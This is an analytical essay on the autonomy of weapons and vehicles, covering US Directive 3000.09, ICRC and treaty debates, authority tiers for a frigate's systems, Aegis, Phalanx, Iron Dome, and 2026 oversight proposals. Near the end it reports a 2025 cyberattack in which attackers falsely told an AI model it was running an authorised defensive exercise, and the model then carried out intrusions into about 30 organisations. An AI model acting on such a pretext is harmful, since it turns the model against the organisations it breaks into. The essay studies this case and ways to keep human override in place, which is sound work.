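The 1972 international collision regulations for ships divide responsibility in a similar way. When two powered vessels cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. The second vessel must hold its course and speed so that the first can predict where it will be. If the first fails to act, the second may manoeuvre, and must eventually do so.

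The regulations make no exception for a vessel with nobody aboard, but some of their requirements are difficult for software to follow. They require a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and refer to the ordinary practice of seamen, which is hard to turn into a condition a computer can check. The crossing rule also covers only two vessels, so an escort boat between two ships could have to hold its course for one and give way to the other.

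Recent accidents had simpler causes. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had hit it and ridden over its deck. In an earlier test, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error.

### When a swarm blocks itself

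Military swarms have to fit many vehicles into a small space, often with cheap sensors. In the OFFSET programme, the US defence research agency DARPA challenged teams to have one person deploy up to 250 small ground vehicles and multi-rotor drones. The programme also produced data on that person's workload. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examines how one team's vehicles got in each other's way.

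Spacing was a problem before takeoff. The team planned for 240 vehicles, but at its own minimum spacing of 2 metres, only 130 fitted into the launch zone at one site and 206 at another. Even that spacing was too small to allow for GPS error, which could reach 5 metres.

After launch, each drone climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and planned its own route, using positions that the other vehicles shared through a central computer. If it found no clear path, it hovered and tried again. Hovering is a sensible fail-safe default for one drone, but a hovering drone blocks others, and these drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. A swarm can therefore get very little done even if every vehicle in it behaves safely.

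Brown and Adams ran 1,600 simulated missions in which 60 drones surveyed 12 buildings, varying the spacing and the launch schedule. Widening the spacing from 2 to 4 metres reduced the total time drones spent blocked. Launching in two or three waves, 90 seconds apart, usually helped too, but at one site six waves were worse than two for one set of buildings. The number of blockages was a misleading measure, since the worst congestion sometimes produced the fewest. Drones stuck over the launch zone never got far enough to be blocked anywhere else.

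The team then analysed a real exercise shift in which 74 vehicles flew or drove. The drones had 195 blockages of less than 30 seconds, and very few lasted more than a minute. The operator intervened in some of them, moving drones to a different height or cancelling their tasks. Simulations of the same plan without those interventions averaged 203 short blockages, so it is hard to tell how much the operator helped, especially as simulated enemy action also sent many of the real drones home early.

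### Positions, priority and strangers

The most basic need in all these systems is good position data. SpaceX complains that many satellite operators publish no predicted paths, while others publish physically impossible ones or understate their uncertainty. SpaceX has a commercial interest in stricter rules for its competitors, but the problem affects any system that relies on other operators' data. Understated uncertainty is particularly harmful because the software will treat a dangerous encounter as safe.

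Vehicles also need a rule for which one moves, and everyone has to know it beforehand. When the collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. Both rules work, though neither has much to do with which vehicle could move more easily. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and there was no agreed rule for which instruction took priority.

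The hardest vehicles to plan for are those that don't coordinate with the others. Many light aircraft lack collision avoidance equipment, and their pilots often rely on looking out of the window. Katz and colleagues put their rate of mid-air collisions in the United States at about one per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the worldwide rate for jet airliners. Some approaches assume no help from the other vehicle. Newer versions of ACAS X can use radar and cameras to detect aircraft that have no transponder, and SpaceX moves its own satellite if it cannot reach the other operator in a high-risk encounter.

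A military group has to assume that some friendly vehicles are not broadcasting their positions. Broadcasting helps other friendly vehicles keep clear and friendly air defences hold their fire, but the enemy can also use the broadcast to target the vehicle. A ship that goes silent for this reason has to rely on areas and routes agreed beforehand, with enough room between them to allow for vehicles that have drifted off course.

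## Which decisions do law and policy leave to people?

A ship that steers itself must obey the collision regulations. If it can also fire by itself, it must follow the policy of the government that owns it and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. US policy does not require a person to approve each shot, and governments have argued for more than ten years about whether international law should.

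The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to the frigate's unarmed escort boats, however autonomous they are. It also excludes mines and cyber capabilities.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies a weapon by what it can do once somebody activates it. Formally, a supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon.

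| Class | What the weapon does once active | On the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | An officer selects the aircraft, and the computer times the shot and guides the missile |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and end the engagement | The computer selects the aircraft and fires, and an officer can stop it |
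| Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and engages targets itself | The computer selects the aircraft and fires, and no officer is in a position to stop it |

Supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it doesn't guarantee the operator time to veto the first shot, as management by exception does. The definition requires only that the operator be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. This may not matter much against a stream of missiles, because an officer who sees a problem can stop the gun after the first burst. But an engagement with a single aircraft may end with the first shot, before the officer can intervene.

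In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track, identify and rank potential targets and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A ship whose software labels a target "hostile" and has an officer press a button to engage it would therefore count as semi-autonomous, even if the officer cannot check the label.

The boundary also depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies, but a type of aircraft does not. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it's unclear whether they are still engaging the group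 the commander selected or are now selecting targets themselves.

A weapon can also change class without a software change. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous in use, but an order could make it autonomous, which illustrates Alberts's distinction between capability and authority.

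### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what kinds of target it may engage. Officials who review new weapons look for human judgment in both planning and use.

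The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by American diplomats at the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A frigate alone in mid-ocean with missiles coming in can reasonably leave more to its computer than the same frigate under an airline route, and a rule strict enough for the air route might get the ship sunk in mid-ocean. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can rarely show that a commander's level of judgment was too low.

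Other requirements are easier to check. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and trained operators must have a clear procedure for switching functions off. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input.

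The directive's glossary also expressly rules out constant abstention as a way of meeting the standard. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". So the Department of Defense accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target in order to have a weapon that works, but the directive doesn't quantify that risk.

### Senior review, and the weapons that skip it

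In the US, autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check the scope for human judgment, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and the lawyers' assessment. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

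Many defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review that US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment, not people) to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack has more incoming threats than the defence or its operators can handle one by one. The weapon must be defending a base with people in it, or a vessel, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

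The exemption makes sense for incoming missiles. A missile has nobody in it, the time to react is very short, and the frigate's crew will probably die if the defence waits too long. The exemption is harder to justify for the unidentified aircraft. An aircraft is arguably materiel even with people inside, and the wording doesn't distinguish it from a missile. If the frigate's computer treats the aircraft as a time-critical attack, a weapon that no senior official has reviewed may select it as a target.

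A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. As written, it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or saturating, so a gun protecting the uncrewed escort boats can qualify in cases where one protecting the frigate's crew would not.

Both exemptions waive only senior review. The requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate human judgment still apply, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside the exempt roles without specific approval. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no official statement that it hasn't.

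### Attempts to change the policy in 2026

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president was directing the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum, NSPM-11, also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That period ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revised directive, and so whether any of the 2023 wording has changed.

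Just Security argued for modest changes, such as a tighter definition of target groups. It also argued that the update should cover AI systems that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. These systems may shape an attack long before any weapon is active, so a policy that covers only weapons could miss them.

The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department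 would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

In the draft, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them. The text closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The text would also write the existing senior review into law, so a future administration could not drop the review by rewriting its own directive.

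The draft also requires "fail-safe mechanisms," but it uses the term more narrowly, to mean mechanisms that let a person take manual control. The nuclear bombers' turn-back rule needed no contact with anyone. Manual control can't help an escort boat that has lost its link, so somebody also has to decide beforehand what the boat will do on its own.

The committee was stricter on nuclear weapons. Its text bans AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. It doesn't include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A person would have to give the order, but software could still choose and rank the targets that person considers. In the terms that Parasuraman and colleagues use, the ban covers the decision to launch but leaves information gathering and analysis open to automation.

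Definitions also matter to companies that supply the armed forces. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. "Fully autonomous" isn't one of the directive's classes. Under the directive, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically is an autonomous weapon even while an officer watches it, but many people would call it fully autonomous only if nobody were watching. Two parties could therefore agree to keep a model out of fully autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether it may help with missile defence.

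### What the law of war asks of the captain

International humanitarian law also applies to defensive fire, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions counts violence against an enemy as an attack even when it is defensive. The frigate's captain therefore has the same three duties when shooting at an incoming aircraft as when attacking an enemy port.

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A missile or a fighter jet is a military objective by its nature, and an airliner is normally a civilian object. If the captain can't tell which is approaching, he or she has to judge whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. In such cases, the protocol presumes that objects normally used for civilian purposes are civilian. A weapons-free order doesn't release the captain from the duty of distinction.

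Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the aircraft turns out to be a missile, but a ferry is passing underneath. Software may be able to estimate the chance that debris hits the ferry, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is excessive when the alternative is a missile hitting the frigate, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

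Precaution requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. The frigate's radio calls are one such step. The duty also includes cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. An officer supervising a weapon can do that, but with an unsupervised weapon, cancellation depends on whether its designers foresaw the kind of evidence that should stop the attack.

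The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, holds that machines can carry out technical tasks but people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that if a weapon picks its own targets after activation, a person can make this judgment only before activation. The ICRC therefore considers the attack to begin when somebody switches the weapon on, and says that person must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

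The argument also counts against weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. If a system keeps learning after activation, the person who switched it on can't know what it will later treat as a target. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind and considers its use unlawful under existing rules. It reaches a similar conclusion about complex swarms that rely on machine learning, because their collective behaviour may be predictable only as a set of probabilities.

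### Limits on target, place and time

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It objects to the latter because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some governments take it as surrender and others only as a request to talk.

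Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but they could engage only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and radars. A truck that soldiers have borrowed would not qualify, because an identical truck may be carrying families away from the fighting. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* also calls for limits on "the duration, geographical scope and scale of use", for keeping the weapons away from civilians, and for supervision by people who can step in and switch them off in time.

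A rough calculation shows how much the limits on place and duration can matter. Suppose the frigate's gun may fire by itself at aircraft within a radius r for a time T. Let ρ be the number of airliners per square kilometre and v their speed. If they fly straight and height is ignored, the expected number that are in the zone at the start or enter it later is

N = ρ(πr² + 2rvT)

The first term is the number of airliners already inside, and the second is the number that arrive. If there is one airliner per 10,000 square kilometres (an invented figure) and airliners fly at 900 km/h, a radius of 5 kilometres and a limit of 10 minutes give an N of about 0.16, so most such periods would pass without an airliner coming near. A radius of 50 kilometres and a limit of 24 hours give an N of about 217. A captain can check beforehand whether any flight is due over the ship in the next 10 minutes, but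 nobody can responsibly judge 217 encounters in advance, especially if some of those aircraft are late, off course or silent.

According to the ICRC, most current practice already falls within limits of this kind. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Its proposals would therefore not affect most supervised missile defence at sea. They would cause more difficulty for a frigate in a busy strait, where a rule against using such weapons near civilians could forbid the automatic mode just when the crew has the least time to react to an attack. The ICRC is concerned that practice is moving away from these limits, towards mobile offensive weapons, swarms and a wider range of targets.

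### No treaty yet

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide whether to make it binding after the draft is finished.

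The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than the title suggests. Under the consensus rule, even much firmer support would not have been enough to adopt a protocol.

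The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president took the case to the UN Security Council, urging in *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026) that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control. Both the ambassador's praise and the ICRC's regret are fair, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but any government that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

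### Where the disagreement lies

In the ICRC's reasoning, the legal judgment on an autonomous weapon comes before activation, and the American directive also allows commanders to make it then. Supporters of binding rules and defenders of the present law therefore disagree less about timing than about whether a person can make that judgment well without fixed limits. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small, and it wants a treaty to impose them. Under the American approach, commanders and reviewers set the limits case by case.

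The best argument for judgment before launch is speed. In 2021 General John Murray, head of US Army Futures Command, accepted that a person might have to make the first decision in defending against a drone swarm, but added, "I'm just not sure any human can keep up with a drone swarm" (Defense One, 2021). If Murray is right, requiring approval for every shot would either lose the base or reduce the operator to pressing a button on demand. A treaty would also bind only the states that joined and complied, so a government might fear that it would slow its own defences but not its enemy's.

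These arguments count against approving each shot separately, but much less against limits on area, time and type of target, which take none of the operator's attention during an attack. A base could let its guns fire by themselves at small drones within 3 kilometres for the next 15 minutes and still keep up with a swarm. A commander under pressure can widen limits set case by case, but not binding ones, and the pressure is likely to be greatest when the situation is least clear.

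Other critics think the wording matters less than whether a supervisor can intervene in practice. To do so, the supervisor must know what is happening, have time to act and have a control that works. Without all three, "meaningful human control", the phrase that the ICRC and many governments prefer, would be no stricter than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate committee's records and incident repository would address this concern by letting investigators find out afterwards what the weapon and its operator did. But such safeguards need funding. The Arms Control Association points out that the committee relied on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work as expected, in the same year that the Pentagon asked to cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

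A time limit built into the weapon depends less on the operator than a veto does. If a frigate's gun leaves its automatic mode after 10 minutes unless the captain renews it, the limit holds even if the officer watching the screen is wrong, busy or dead. However, the limit does not protect an airliner that arrives before the 10 minutes are up.

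## How is authority divided between machine and operator?

A 10-minute limit on a gun's automatic mode restricts only one kind of action. The frigate's computer can take many others, from nudging an escort boat sideways to jamming a radar, and the captain needs a rule for each. One way to set these rules is to sort the actions into authority tiers. All actions in a tier share one rule on who decides and what happens if no decision comes.

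### How to sort the actions

Software controls the F-16's automatic pull-up, but the captain decides whether the frigate fires at an unidentified aircraft. Urgency alone can't explain this difference, because both actions may have to happen within seconds. They differ in severity, reversibility and how certain anyone can be about what is ahead. Harm to third parties is another criterion, since the frigate's decoy could endanger people such as the crew of a passing freighter.

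An operator can approve an interception only if there is time to decide. Suppose a frigate detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 metres a second, which will hit in 20 seconds. If an interceptor has to launch at least 8 seconds before impact, the officer has at most 12 seconds to decide. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of USS Carney, an American destroyer attacked from Yemen, had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

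Severe or irreversible actions can wait for a person's judgement if there is time. If there isn't, the captain has to decide beforehand whether acting needlessly or failing to act would be worse. But a lack of time favours delegation only when the software can identify what it is acting against, because a computer that fires at an unidentified aircraft after one second has no better evidence than an officer who hesitates for 160 seconds.

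For the frigate, these criteria support a division like the one below. The times are illustrative.

| Action | Who decides | Time limit | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route change | Machine inside an approved corridor, officer outside it | 2 minutes for the officer to answer | Stay inside the corridor |
| Separation between vessels | Machine | None, because it corrects constantly | Follow the agreed right-of-way rule |
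| Evasive turn | Machine, unless the officer vetoes it | 3 seconds to veto | Turn, if the water is clear |
| Sensor use | Machine for listening, officer for switching on a radar | 30 seconds | Keep the present setting |
| Decoys and jamming | Machine against a confirmed missile with no other vessel nearby, otherwise officer | 5 seconds for the officer to answer | Hold |
| Interception of an uncrewed missile or drone | Machine inside the captain's limits, with a veto for the officer | Until the last useful moment to launch | Fire if the target meets every limit, otherwise hold |
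| Fire at a possibly crewed aircraft | Captain | Approval lapses after 15 seconds, or sooner if the aircraft changes course | Hold fire |

A base can't turn away, so the rows on movement would apply to its patrol vehicles and drones. Its interceptions would also need tighter limits if people live nearby.

Sensor use carries risk because a radar transmission can reveal the ship's position, and switching the radar off doesn't undo that. Decoys and jamming have their own row because a single automatic mode can otherwise cover too much. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text, describes a ship defence system that recommends engagements to operators. In automatic mode, the system can fire weapons, jam, launch decoys or combine them. If a captain wants only automatic gunfire, the system might also launch a decoy that drifts towards a freighter.

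The last row leaves the frigate's crew exposed, but less than it may seem. If the aircraft launches a missile, the row above applies to the missile, and the ship can intercept it without waiting for the captain. This exception doesn't help if the aircraft drops bombs or its pilot flies it into the ship, so the captain may still have to fire on incomplete evidence.

The software's label determines whether a contact falls in the last row or the one above. If the software wrongly labels a contact "missile", the decision moves from the captain to the machine without anyone having chosen this. A contact should therefore stay in the stricter row until there is positive evidence that nobody is aboard.

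### Setting limits and taking them back

The captain can limit delegated authority by place, period, target class and number of actions. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), by a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes how American forces have used the first three. The CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, but did not respond to surface ships. Civilians don't travel by submarine in the deep ocean, so restricting the mine to one target class removed most of the risk to them.

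LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that American developers designed to hunt missile launchers, shows where such limits can fail. It could fly about 110 kilometres and then search some 160 square kilometres for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A radio link would have let an operator approve attacks, but it would have added cost and given an enemy another weakness to exploit.

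A limit on the number of actions guards against repeated faults. If false radar returns look like missiles, a cap of four interceptions per 10 minutes keeps the ship from using up its ammunition on them. But the same cap could get the ship sunk in a real attack. USS Carney faced twelve drones and two cruise missiles over 10 hours, according to Task & Purpose, and a cap of four would probably have been enough at that pace. If all 14 had arrived within two minutes, the system would have needed permission to fire at ten of them. One compromise is to alert the captain at the fourth interception and let the system continue firing only at targets that several sensors confirm.

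The machine's authority can shrink when its period expires, the ship leaves the approved area, or a sensor fails. An officer can also withdraw it. Work notes that crews can quickly return Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, and Patriot, the Army's air defence system, to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Software can safely be allowed to give up authority on its own, at least where holding back is safe, but a person should have to restore it. Otherwise the frigate's computer could respond to a frightening radar picture, which may be the result of a fault, by switching itself from needing an operator's consent to acting unless an operator vetoes. The captain also has to decide what happens to an action already under way when authority is withdrawn, because closing the launchers doesn't bring back an interceptor in flight.

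### Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome

Aegis crews write some of these limits themselves. In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), US Navy commander Montgomery explains that crews load if-then rules, called doctrine statements, into the system before a deployment. A rule can refer to a contact's position, course, speed, identity and response to a friend-or-foe signal. Crews should update the rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

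Aegis can go from detection to launch without human intervention, but in 2019 the Navy deliberately required a person to intervene before launch. It did this partly through rules and partly through a keyed switch that disabled the missile launchers. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports that the Navy reserved the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

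Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that they regarded lethal force as the commanding officer's decision. They also didn't trust the system to fire unaided, partly because they didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements interacted. Radar can also report contacts that don't exist, especially near a coast. But the paper argues that relying on a person as a backstop is becoming more dangerous as missiles get faster. In its fictional opening, a destroyer has fewer than five seconds left when the alarm sounds, and its launchers are switched off. The story makes a fair case against using one peacetime setting for every threat, but a weaker case for general automatic fire, since the paper also warns that an accidental launch near a Chinese outpost could look like an attack on China.

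The Phalanx gun is a ship's last layer of defence. According to the U.S. Navy, it can independently search for, evaluate, track and engage a target, then check whether the target was destroyed. SIPRI describes three tests that the gun's software applies: the object must be approaching, its predicted path must hit the ship, and its speed must lie within a range the crew can adjust.

None of these tests identifies the object. The speed test couldn't distinguish an airliner from a missile flying equally fast, but the path test would usually spare the airliner, because an aircraft cruising overhead isn't going to hit the ship. Like Auto GCAS, Phalanx also acts late, when a collision course is easier to predict. This approach works well against missiles but offers little protection to a light aircraft whose lost or curious pilot is flying straight at the ship.

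SIPRI assumes that operators normally supervise guns of this type without approving each burst, though it found too little public information to compare countries' rules. It also notes that a land-based version of Phalanx engages only airborne projectiles, while the ship's version can also fire at fast boats. This seems to be because mistakes on land are more likely to hurt bystanders.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, first separates rockets heading for populated areas from those that will fall in open ground, which it leaves alone to save interceptors, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an account from the system's testing period, reports that the software compared more than 800 possible interceptions for each remaining target. It excluded those that broke rules such as no-fire zones, then proposed one for the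 operator's approval.

That is management by consent, but the operator may have little time to decide. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, an operator describes having only three to five seconds for some decisions and more for others. Nobody can check 800 solutions in that time, but the operator can check where the rocket is heading and whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. Those checks may be enough, since the main loss from a needless launch is usually an interceptor. SIPRI reports that the choice between approval and veto depends on the threat and the circumstances, so the testing-period arrangement may not apply in a heavy attack.

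Israel also automates much of the choice between interceptor systems. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* reports that in March 2026 the air defence network was making this choice under an air force policy that took account of stockpiles and active batteries. Arrow interceptors can destroy a ballistic missile above the atmosphere, so most of the debris burns up on the way down. David's Sling intercepts at a lower altitude, and more of the debris lands in Israel. An official told a newspaper that the damage from falling debris was "hardly being counted at all". The officers who write the policy are therefore making a decision that affects third parties, possibly weeks before anyone approves a launch.

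### Interceptor drones and uncrewed wingmen

Ukraine has delegated more authority to its Octopus drone. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes the drone as built to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that during a saturation attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire under preset rules. The article doesn't report how often Octopus attacks the wrong object, which would be the best test of that argument.

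The same article describes a different arrangement for Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate those targets and allocate the weapons. They can often delay a strike on a ground target by a few minutes, and soldiers or civilians may be nearby.

Collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, would have functions in nearly every row of the frigate's table. A pilot can't steer several other jets while flying one, so software has to handle their routes and spacing. Under the criteria, software could also manage most of their sensors. Control of their missiles is harder to delegate because many of the aircraft the jets might meet have a pilot aboard. The table's last row would require a person to approve each shot at a crewed aircraft, and that person may be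 in a cockpit, under attack, and relying on a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

### Why interception is delegated further

Missiles and most attack drones have nobody aboard, and defenders can die if they wait. Defenders can also learn much of what they need to know from a missile's path. An object about to hit a ship is a danger whatever its operator intended, whereas an approaching person or aircraft may have an innocent purpose that no sensor can detect.

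Active protection systems, which armoured vehicles use to shoot at incoming anti-tank missiles, are the extreme case. SIPRI found that all 17 models in its data could do so without human approval. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away, and no crew could approve a shot in that time. Even so, the United States had not formally fielded such a system by 2017, partly because the explosive countermeasures could hurt soldiers and civilians near the vehicle.

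Buyers have been reluctant to let guns aimed at people fire by themselves. South Korea's DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to find, warn and shoot intruders without an operator. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the order to fire. DODAAM said that every customer used that mode.

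Campaigners for new rules partly accept this distinction. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that systems like Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* notes that earlier systems were mostly defensive, often fixed in place with their operators beside them, and limited in what they could target.

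These conditions matter as much as whether a system is defensive. In Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, an analyst and former US Army Ranger, rejects the claim that Aegis sets a precedent for weapons that search for targets unsupervised. He argues that the comparison would hold only if the crew switched Aegis to full automatic, pointed the ship at enemy territory and got off.

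The case for delegation is also weaker for drones than for missiles. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, which gives an officer time to examine it. It may also resemble a light aircraft on radar. But if 30 drones arrive together, one officer has less than 7 seconds for each, so it makes sense to delegate interception during a saturation attack and return control to the officer when the attack ends. A permanent automatic mode would treat a single stray drone, or a small aeroplane, as part of a swarm.

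### Three proposals from 2026

Burak Oktenli, a researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes four possible outcomes for an autonomous system's request to act: act, hand to a human, hold or abort. A hold lasts for a fixed time, and the system aborts if it hasn't received the required authority by then. Low-stakes actions such as repositioning could go ahead without approval, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person to authorise it.

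Oktenli would put the check outside the AI model, preferably in hardware that the model doesn't control, because of a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used a false story that the model was conducting an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of the intrusions into about 30 organisations. A separate check that looks for the captain's authorisation can't be bypassed with a story like this, but false data can still mislead it. If an enemy feeds the ship a false radar track, both the model and the outside check may receive it.

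Aborting is also a better default for attack than for defence. If an officer doesn't respond to a request to intercept an incoming missile, aborting the interception may lose the ship. The four outcomes cover this case only if the captain has authorised such interceptions beforehand, so that the outcome is "act" and the system doesn't ask the officer. Under Oktenli's proposal, the system enforces the tiers and the captain chooses them. Oktenli argues for this design but reports no test results.

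Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, develop a more detailed scheme for software that defends computer networks. Its name comes from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. An organisation sets limits on which assets the software may touch, when, with what sensitivity of data and by what responses. The software is always in one of four states:

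| State | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve |
| Reversible automated | Act, if it can undo the action within a set time |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions approved in advance, which people must review afterwards |
| Halt | Nothing beyond a minimum-risk set of functions |

The scheme also turns supervision into a number, the probability that a qualified person could override the software within a set time:

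P = Pr(qualified override within the time limit, given the current state and moment)

Kang and colleagues would estimate P, the probability that an operator can stop the weapon in time, from records of how fast people acknowledge alerts, whether the override channel works and who is on call. As an invented example, suppose a qualified officer is at the frigate's console 95% of the time, the override works in 98% of those cases, and the officer reacts fast enough in 80% of the cases where it works. P is then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 74%. In roughly one case in four, nobody could stop a weapon that was nominally under supervision.

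That figure would be useful beside each row of the frigate's table. But if it were calculated from records of quiet watches, it would be too high for a saturation attack. It also measures only whether someone could intervene, not whether they would notice the mistake. Kang and colleagues report no measured values and test their scheme on two imagined failures.

In one case, the software detects files being renamed in bulk during an approved migration that nobody had entered into the limits, classifies it as ransomware and isolates an important server. In the other, a clock error causes many logins to fail, and the software locks out every account in the organisation before a person hears about it. The remedies would suit a warship too. The software should only advise when information about planned activity is missing, mass lockouts should need two people's approval, and repeated false alarms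 should suspend the software's authority. The scheme also lets the limits widen temporarily when the evidence of an attack is severe, which deserves more caution because an attacker who can fake that evidence may be able to give the software more power.

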